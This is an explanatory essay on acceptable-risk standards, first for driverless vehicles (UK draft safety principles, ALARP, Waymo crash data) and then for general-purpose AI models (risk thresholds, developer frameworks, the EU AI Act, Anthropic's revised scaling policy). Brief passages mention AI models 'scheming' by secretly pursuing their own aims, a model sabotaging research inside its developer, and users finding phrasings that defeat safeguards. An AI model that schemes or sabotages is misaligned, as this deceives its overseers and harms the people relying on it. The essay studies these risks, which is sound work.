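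The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows a vehicle to drive itself on British roads only if it passes a self-driving test, which requires it to travel "safely and legally" without human control. The transport secretary must judge safety with particular regard to a statement of safety principles. Under the Act, that statement must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for British roads to be safer than they would be without these vehicles.

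In June 2026, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) set out a draft statement for consultation that puts the minimum standard at the level of a careful and competent driver, although the Act would have allowed a higher one. The department considers this more demanding than a comparison with the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. It rejected a higher standard partly because nobody had defined one and partly because it feared that extra requirements would delay vehicles that could save lives. A draft United Nations regulation, which could take effect in early 2027, uses the same standard.

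The draft describes careful driving through ten principles instead of a crash rate. For example, vehicles should anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather and respond safely to emergency services. The department refused to set a numerical target because early trials would be too small to show whether a vehicle met it, human crash rates vary between roads, and crash statistics arrive too late to inform a decision on authorisation.

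A driverless car can pass an ordinary driving test and still fail in a way that a careful person would not. This is a weakness in judging vehicles by their behaviour, because the department assumes that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers, and that roads will become safer as a result. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi that struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian and then pulled over, dragging the person underneath it.

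The Act's two aims can also conflict. Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor, point out that buses and trains are much safer than cars. If robotaxis drew passengers away from public transport, deaths could rise even if each robotaxi drove as safely as a careful human driver.

### Does the British statement require improvement?

The ten principles were still a draft in October 2026. The consultation had closed on 9 September, according to the law firm CMS, but techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* reported in October that the department still had to analyse the responses and that Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect.

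Principle 6, that vehicles should improve road safety "for all", comes closest to ALARP. This includes seeking to minimise risk and avoiding a disproportionate increase in risk to any group. Taken literally, minimising risk is stricter than ALARP because it takes no account of cost, but "seeking to" weakens it. *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, written by Clinch and Chamberlayne for the law firm Stewarts, asks the department to require "active steps" instead, but accepts that this might be too ambitious at first.

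Even with that change, Principle 6 would mainly describe how a vehicle should drive. It would not require the company to check each year whether a better sensor had become affordable. The department considered a principle under which companies would share lessons from incidents and make improvements, but left it out. It said this would fit better in other parts of the regime, since authorisation conditions can require companies to update vehicles and share what they learn.

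A duty to improve could therefore still appear in those conditions. The details depend on another consultation, which techUK expects around the turn of the year. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) anticipates wider deployment from 2027. The transport secretary will also have to report each year on whether the vehicles are achieving the Act's two aims. That report could show a decline in safety, but a fleet that stayed just above the minimum would pass every year.

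### Safer overall, more dangerous for pedestrians

**Positive risk balance** means that the roads are less risky with automated vehicles than without them, including fewer crashes on average than a human driver would have. The Act's second aim is a version of this. The European definition of unreasonable risk is slightly weaker, because a system passes with the same overall risk as manual driving.

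Koopman and Widen object that a good total can hide harm to one group. They imagine automated vehicles that halve all road deaths while doubling the number of pedestrians killed. The hypothetical shuttle service could produce this result. In its accident figures, collisions with pedestrians and cyclists cause 0.9 of the one expected death a year. Suppose it replaced human-driven vehicles that caused two deaths a year, and count everyone killed in its other accidents as a vehicle occupant:

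| People killed | Deaths a year, human-driven vehicles | Deaths a year, hypothetical shuttle service |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Vehicle occupants | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The service has a positive risk balance, and under the European definition its risk would not be unreasonable. Whether it would satisfy Principle 6 depends on the meaning of "disproportionate", which the draft does not define. Doubling one group's risk looks disproportionate when everyone else is much safer, but the department could argue that the total benefit justifies it.

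A designer could add a constraint that no group may face more risk than it did with human drivers. If this constraint were absolute, it would keep the hypothetical shuttles off the road, and one more person would die each year. The operator should first look for measures that protect the worse-off group. Suppose measures A and B prevent only pedestrian and cyclist deaths. A would reduce these deaths from 0.9 to 0.5 a year, and B would bring them down to 0.4, below the figure with human drivers. The graded penalty narrowly allowed the operator to refuse B, but the group constraint would require it.

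Some evidence suggests that the burden of robotaxis can fall unevenly. Koopman and Widen report that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents recorded by the San Francisco Fire Department happened around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. The district also has an unusually high number of emergency calls, so robotaxis there had more chances to get in the way of a fire engine. Without knowing how often robotaxis and fire engines met, we can't tell from the count whether the vehicles behaved worse there.

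A positive balance also has to last, and *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* points out that a software update with a serious fault could reverse it. It also describes avoiding an increase in net harm as "table stakes", the minimum a company must do before anyone considers other kinds of safety.

### Is ALARP both too rigorous and too lax?

Koopman and Widen also criticise ALARP, in a discussion of a British defence standard, and their criticism suggests that it might be too strict, too lax, or both. They consider it stricter in some ways than the car industry's usual test, the absence of unreasonable risk, because it requires further reductions wherever practicable. But they warn that it leaves a serious gap when a technology is so new that nobody has a practicable way to make it acceptably safe.

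ALARP is too lax on its own. Suppose an early version of the hypothetical shuttle service caused 20 deaths a year, and every measure that would make the vehicles safer cost grossly more than its benefit was worth. Suspending the service would prevent harm valued at £40 million a year, but with a disproportion factor of 10, the operator could refuse if suspension would cost it more than £400 million a year.

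HSE's ceiling prevents this, because 20 deaths a year is twice what it allows. But a second version that caused eight deaths a year would be under the ceiling, and would be tolerable under HSE's framework if it had no practicable improvements left, even though human drivers would have caused only two deaths. It would fail the European definition and the British standard. For a vehicle that replaces human drivers, the comparison with them is therefore a more useful ceiling than HSE's general figure of 1 in 10,000.

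Whether ALARP is too strict depends on whether a safety measure delays the service. The hypothetical shuttles cause one death a year where human drivers would cause two, so delaying them for six months to install measure A would lead to half an extra death on average. If the operator can launch first and add A six months later, the town avoids that loss and still benefits from A afterwards. ALARP is compatible with that order, but an operator that expects to be prosecuted over any missing measure may prefer to wait. British rules make waiting more likely because they generally exclude deaths caused by other people's cars from the operator's calculation.

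Koopman and Widen propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints, which could include a positive risk balance, limits on individual risk and limits on patterns of harm. The hypothetical service that doubled pedestrian deaths would count as unsafe under this definition. But once a vehicle meets every constraint, further improvements are optional, as they are under a cost budget. Their definition of safety engineering does include feedback from vehicles in use, which can uncover new hazards and lead to new constraints.

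### What one company's record can test

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes the most detailed safety record of any such service. Its results up to June 2026 cover about 271 million miles driven without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those an average human driver would have had over the same distance in the same areas, using human crash rates for surface streets.

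| Period and distance | Type of crash | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| To January 2025, 56.7 million miles | Injury to a pedestrian | 92% |
| To January 2025, 56.7 million miles | Injury to a cyclist | 82% |
| To January 2025, 56.7 million miles | Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% |
| To March 2026, over 220 million miles | Any reported injury | 82% |
| To June 2026, 271 million miles | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% |
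| To June 2026, 271 million miles | Serious injury or death | 95% |

The first three results come from Waymo's peer-reviewed paper and the fourth from Waymo (2026), a company update.

The 95% reduction means 55 fewer serious crashes, which implies that human drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo had about three. The estimated reduction is uncertain because Waymo had so few crashes. If the human figure is exact, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 99%. The airbag figures imply that Waymo had about 78 crashes where human drivers would have had 435, which gives an interval of about 78% to 86%.

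Errors in the human figure would widen both intervals. Human drivers don't report every minor crash, so analysts have to estimate the rest. The result also depends on which outcome they measure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier study of 7.1 million Waymo miles, which found 80% fewer injury-reported crashes but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, but the result for serious crashes is robust. Even if the true human figure were 29 instead of 58, the pessimistic end of the interval would still be a reduction of about 70%.

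Insurance claims provide a partly independent check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers overall. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the comparison was limited to newer cars with modern driver assistance. Waymo supplied data for this study too.

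These results are strong evidence of a positive risk balance for injuries in the areas where Waymo operates. They also suggest that this doesn't come with more injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. They don't directly test the British standard of a careful and competent driver, because the benchmark is an average driver. But a careful and competent driver would need to have about 85% fewer serious crashes than average to match even the pessimistic end of Waymo's interval, so Waymo would probably meet the standard on that measure. Crash counts also leave out some behaviour that the British principles cover. By August 2023, San Francisco's emergency services had reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, though Koopman and Widen found none that had definitely harmed anyone.

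Deaths are much harder to assess. At the American rate of 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had three or four fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven. Even if Waymo had none, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is the bottom of the human range. The national rate is also a poor match for city streets, because it includes rural roads and motorways.

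Showing that a vehicle meets the European figure takes still more data. At an average speed of 20 miles an hour, Waymo's 271 million miles represent about 14 million hours. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was below 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, Waymo would need 30 million hours, or 600 million miles, without a death. Its total grew by about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, and at that pace it would reach 600 million in early 2028. The software will change many times before then, and older miles may be weak evidence about the latest version.

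The British government's refusal to set a numerical target is therefore well founded for deaths, but less so for airbag crashes. At Waymo's rates, a service would have about three such crashes in 10 million miles, compared with 16 for human drivers. That distance would be just enough to show with 95% confidence that the service's rate was less than half the human one. A hundred taxis each driving 50,000 miles a year would cover it in two years, though a trial would take longer where human drivers crash less often.

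American results can't be applied directly to Britain. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that Waymo's vehicles drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The draft British principles also require comparisons with similar places and with British drivers.

Regulators cannot use Waymo's published totals to test a limit on individual risk either, because the totals don't show how often the same resident encounters its vehicles. They also don't show whether the company has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce risk. Three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58 is a very good record, but an inspector applying ALARP would ask what could have prevented those three, what it would have cost and why the company had not done it.

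## Do these criteria carry over to general-purpose AI models?

A general-purpose AI model writes text and code for users all over the world, including some who mean harm, so no one can count its uses and the people it might affect the way a shuttle operator can count its vehicles, its trips and the people who live along its routes. There is also no record from which to estimate the frequency of the disasters that developers fear most, such as an engineered pandemic. Most developers have therefore set limits on what a model may be able to do without strong safeguards, rather than on the number of deaths they expect it to cause.

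### Compute, capability and risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguished three kinds of threshold for the most advanced models:

- A **compute threshold** is an amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risk", and their developers have extra duties.
- A **capability threshold** is an ability that calls for stronger safeguards, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon.
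- A **risk threshold** is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. HSE's ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year is a risk threshold.

Compute is easy to measure but is a very rough guide to danger. Capability is a better guide, although the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. A risk threshold limits the harm directly, but applying it requires an estimate of the risk.

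Koessler and her co-authors see several advantages in risk thresholds. A company that sets its limit in advance cannot decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. It can also apply the same limit to the risk from cyberattacks and from biological attacks, whereas separate capability thresholds may allow far more risk from one than from the other. A regulator that sets a risk threshold leaves companies free to find better or cheaper safeguards.

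The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to divide the estimate among separate assessors. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much a model helps with acquiring materials and another how much it helps with releasing the weapon, so that no assessor controls the final figure.

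Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that risk thresholds "inform" decisions without determining them. A company would use a risk threshold to help set its capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those when deciding whether to train or release a model. It could also compare its risk estimates directly with the risk threshold, as one consideration among several. For instance, an estimate above the threshold could oblige the company to notify its board or commission outside tests.

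### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Suppose 100 groups attempt a biological attack in a given year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 1%. If a company decides that its model may add at most 0.1 percentage points to that figure, the model may raise each group's chance of success by about a tenth, to 1.1 in 10,000. The capability threshold is the level of biological skill at which the company expects the model to raise that chance by more.

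If 1,000 groups would try, the starting risk is about 9.5%, and the same risk threshold allows the model to improve each group's chance by only about a hundredth. The capability threshold therefore becomes roughly ten times stricter. Developers know little about how many groups would try. Governments know more, but their intelligence is usually secret.

The limit is also hard to choose. HSE's individual ceiling is far too loose for a product with worldwide reach. If a model exposed all 8 billion people to a 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year, it would meet the public limit while killing 800,000 people a year. At the broadly acceptable boundary of 1 in a million, it would still kill 8,000 a year.

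A limit on large accidents is more relevant, but regulators disagree about such limits even for familiar hazards. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable frequencies from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. Extending the 0.01/N line to a million deaths would allow one such disaster every 100 million years. That line is based on a judgement about Canvey Island, so it is a weak basis for a limit on pandemics.

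### What developers and regulators have adopted

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They could define these thresholds by capability, estimated risk or other factors. Anthropic had already published a capability-based policy in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

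Developers' frameworks differ in what happens at a threshold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes Meta's thresholds as tripwires that lead to outcomes such as "stop development". OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 frameworks relied more on requiring stronger safeguards at each threshold. Developers also often omitted a safety margin for errors in their assessments.

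Capabilities can be hard to measure too. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It has since revised its definition of the threshold twice. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

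Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models to show how they will meet their duties under the AI Act. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, signatories must set criteria for acceptable risk and include a safety margin. The margin should allow for tests that fail to reveal a model's full abilities, improvements after the assessment and safeguards that users manage to evade. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards and reassess the risk, halt deployment or recall the model. Unlike ALARP, this process doesn't require companies to look for further reductions once the risk is acceptable.

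Article 9 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category defined by use, such as AI for selecting job applicants. A general-purpose model is not in this category merely because it is powerful. Article 9 requires that the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, "is judged to be acceptable", but it gives no number. It also requires developers to use design to eliminate or reduce the risks they identify, as far as technically feasible. This resembles ALARP but refers to feasibility instead of weighing cost against benefit.

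| Rule or policy | Ceiling | Duty to reduce risk further |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold in the AI Act | None; it identifies models for extra duties | None in the threshold itself |
| Capability threshold in a company's framework | Yes, if the company must stop when its safeguards are inadequate | None in the threshold itself |
| EU code of practice | Yes, using the company's own criteria | None once the risk is acceptable |
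| Article 9 of the AI Act | Yes, without a number | Yes, through design, as far as technically feasible |
| Anthropic's policy of July 2026 | Only in certain competitive situations | Public goals, and an effort to match better safeguards elsewhere |

Among the entries for general-purpose models, Anthropic's policy comes closest to a continuing duty. The company publishes goals for better safeguards, grades its own progress and sets new goals when it meets the old ones. It also promises "a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if that safeguard is significantly better and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost. HSE's inspectors use relevant good practice in much the same way. But Anthropic does not promise to delay a model while it catches up, and it describes its published goals as "not hard commitments".

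### Why the probabilities are missing

Engineers in the nuclear industry estimate the probability of rare disasters by breaking them into smaller failures. A 1975 American study of reactor safety traced how pump faults, valve faults and human errors could combine to cause a meltdown, then multiplied the probabilities of those failures. The method works if engineers can list the important failures in advance.

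*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains why risk modelling suits general-purpose models poorly. The models work in open-ended settings, their reasoning is opaque, and their output may hide its own errors. The EU code asks companies for "state of the art" risk modelling, but experts do not agree on what that is. One proposal follows selected attack scenarios step by step, but it may miss important routes to harm. Another uses Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of each event depends on others, but these need many probabilities that experts find hard to judge.

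Attackers present a further difficulty because, unlike road hazards such as ice, they look for the weakest part of a system's safeguards and tell others about it. A safeguard that blocks 99.9% of harmful requests in a test may block far fewer once someone finds a phrasing that defeats it. The confidence limits used for the hypothetical shuttle service relied on the assumption that conditions after release would resemble those in the test, which is least plausible when users are trying to make them different. Constraints on individual prompts have the same weakness.

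Ziosi and colleagues describe two recent ways of modelling attacks. One identifies the hardest steps in an attack and estimates how much cheaper AI makes them. The other divides an attack into a sequence of events, sets a baseline without AI, uses benchmark results to help estimate AI's effect, and combines the figures into an overall risk estimate. Its developers have applied it to nine models of cybersecurity risk. Such risk models are more useful for comparing safeguards than for proving that an AI model's risk is below a ceiling, because an error in the assumed number of attackers may affect two safeguards equally and leave their ranking unchanged.

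### Can ALARP handle extreme severity?

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan note that the severity of a disaster that could kill everyone "would appear to be infinite" in a risk assessment, so even a tiny probability seems to make the risk intolerable. They present ALARP as a solution, because it lets the risk owner stop reducing the risk once further measures would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit.

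ALARP is practical because someone who can't estimate the probability of extinction can still list possible safeguards, compare them with good practice and ask why the developer has not adopted each one. Feakins and his co-authors mention a training method from OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced the risk of "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. A developer with a safety budget of 1% could stop there, but ALARP would also require it to ask whether a cheap measure could reduce the remaining risk.

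However, the calculation behind ALARP does not solve the problem of severity. If the harm counts as infinite, so does the benefit of any measure that makes it less likely, and no finite cost is grossly disproportionate. The developer must then adopt every such measure, including not building the model.

Treating the harm as finite gives an answer, but not a stable one. Suppose a safeguard would halve the yearly chance of a disaster that kills 100 million people. One analyst puts the present chance at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 10 million. With the value of preventing a fatality at £2 million and a disproportion factor of 10, the results are:

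| Present chance a year | Expected deaths prevented a year | Most the developer must pay a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | £100 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | 5 | £100 million |

Records of past disasters could not show which analyst is right. The answer also depends on moral choices, such as whether to count people who would never be born if humanity died out. The value of preventing a fatality is a poor guide here, since officials use it for small risks spread over many people, not for the end of a society.

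A more serious objection is that the judgement may be made by a developer with a financial interest in the result. Suppose a three-month delay for extra safety work would cost a developer £5 billion. At a factor of 10, it must accept the delay if this prevents at least 250 expected deaths. If the work would lower the chance of a disaster with a million deaths by 1 in 1,000, it would prevent 1,000 expected deaths, and the developer would have to wait. If the developer's own analysts put the reduction at 1 in 10,000, the figure would be 100, and it could go ahead. The lower estimate would benefit its shareholders, but strangers would bear most of the harm if it was wrong.

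British law limits this conflict of interest. An inspector can reject the operator's figures, and in a prosecution the operator must prove that it did everything reasonably practicable. A developer that applies ALARP only under its own policy faces neither check. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators should ideally set the limits, because they have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies when the harm falls on others.

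An honest ALARP analysis of a general-purpose model, like one of a driverless vehicle, can still leave too much risk. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about robots that keep learning after release. A developer that borrowed ALARP would therefore also need to set an upper limit on risk.

### A baseline that moves

Some developers measure **marginal risk**, the difference between the risk with their model and the risk in some comparison case. This makes sense for harms that existed before AI. Criminals would attack computer networks without it, so a developer should not be held responsible for every attack. If another company already offers an equally dangerous model, withholding a new one may protect nobody.

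The result depends on what a model is compared with. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers variously compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model. They warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk rises while each release looks like a small step. European transport regulators use a similar test, requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the existing one. This prevents the gradual rise in risk that a rule permitting a small increase each time would allow.

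Suppose the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack would be 1% a year without AI, and each developer may release a model if it adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the risk at the time of release. After 20 releases that each add the full 0.1 points, the risk is 3% a year, and every release has met the rule. If every developer had to measure the total increase from the original 1%, only the first release would have met it.

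Companies can also use each other's models to justify their own. Suppose either of two similar models would raise the risk from 1% to 1.5%, and attackers need only one of them. Once both are available, withdrawing either leaves the risk at 1.5%, so each company can claim a marginal risk of zero even though together they have raised the risk by half. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies also count models they expect competitors to release, each may behave recklessly because it assumes the others will.

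Radiation protection avoids this by limiting the total dose from all planned sources and giving each source a smaller share. An equivalent for AI would need an estimate of the whole industry's risk and an authority that could divide up the permitted total. Until those exist, measuring risk against a fixed baseline, such as the world before these models existed, would at least show how much it has increased overall.

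### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, included a limit similar to HSE's ceiling. It defined capability levels and the safeguards needed at each to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. According to GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

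The second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in October 2024, kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, according to the company's record of changes. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider it would no longer abide by its commitment to pause, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

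In the July version, Anthropic argued that total risk depends on every developer, so if one paused while others continued with weak protections, the others would set the pace of development. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but wanted to prepare for it. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the industry.

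Anthropic still promises to delay some models, but only those that could automate AI research, and only in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their overall level of protection. The policy requires no delay in the most dangerous case, a close race against a careless competitor. None of the four revisions between April and July restored the earlier commitment, though the first clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

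Anthropic now publishes a report every three to six months judging whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, instead of setting a ceiling. HSE's objection to using the utility criterion alone applies here, because under that criterion large enough benefits can justify any level of danger. Anthropic has added some procedural checks. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve, and the report must cover competitors' safeguards. The company also promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk even when its own contribution is small.

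The person who led the rewrite defends it in *responsible scaling policy v3*, arguing that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outside observers regard the change as a broken commitment, and that some conclude no laboratory's safety promises are worth much.

Anthropic argues that stopping alone might not make the world safer. The nearest British parallel is ONR's exception for nuclear storage sites in the unacceptable region whose operators can't just switch off the hazard. However, Anthropic can stop adding to the hazard, and it decides for itself when the exception applies, whereas a storage operator has to satisfy ONR.

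The revision is therefore good evidence that a voluntary ceiling is unstable under competition, but weaker evidence against ceilings in general. HSE's limits apply to every operator, so a company that respects them doesn't lose business to one that ignores them. Anthropic draws a similar conclusion, recommending that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate.

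### Requiring a safety case before training continues

A regulator could apply a ceiling earlier by requiring an approved safety case before a large training run starts or continues. A release decision comes too late to prevent some harms, because thieves could steal a model before release and a model used only inside the company could sabotage research there. Feakins and his co-authors criticise AI developers' safety cases for concentrating on deployment, whereas engineers in other industries start theirs at the design stage. For a language model, design decisions would include whether to remove material about dangerous pathogens from the training data.

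At that stage, the developer would have to argue about abilities the model did not yet have. It could forecast them from earlier models and set checkpoints during the training run, each with a test result that would force a halt. The regulator would also have to decide which runs were small enough to be exempt, and a compute threshold would work for this.

Such a requirement would be a ceiling only if someone other than the developer judged the safety case and a failed case stopped the run. The reviewer would also need a standard. In its industry recommendations, Anthropic asks for "a strong argument" against catastrophic harm instead of a list of controls, and admits that developers may differ widely on what counts as good risk assessment. A risk threshold would give reviewers a common level of harm to argue about, even if the estimates were rough. To create a duty to reduce risk below that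 level, the regulator would also have to make the developer list the safeguards it had rejected, with the cost and expected benefit of each.
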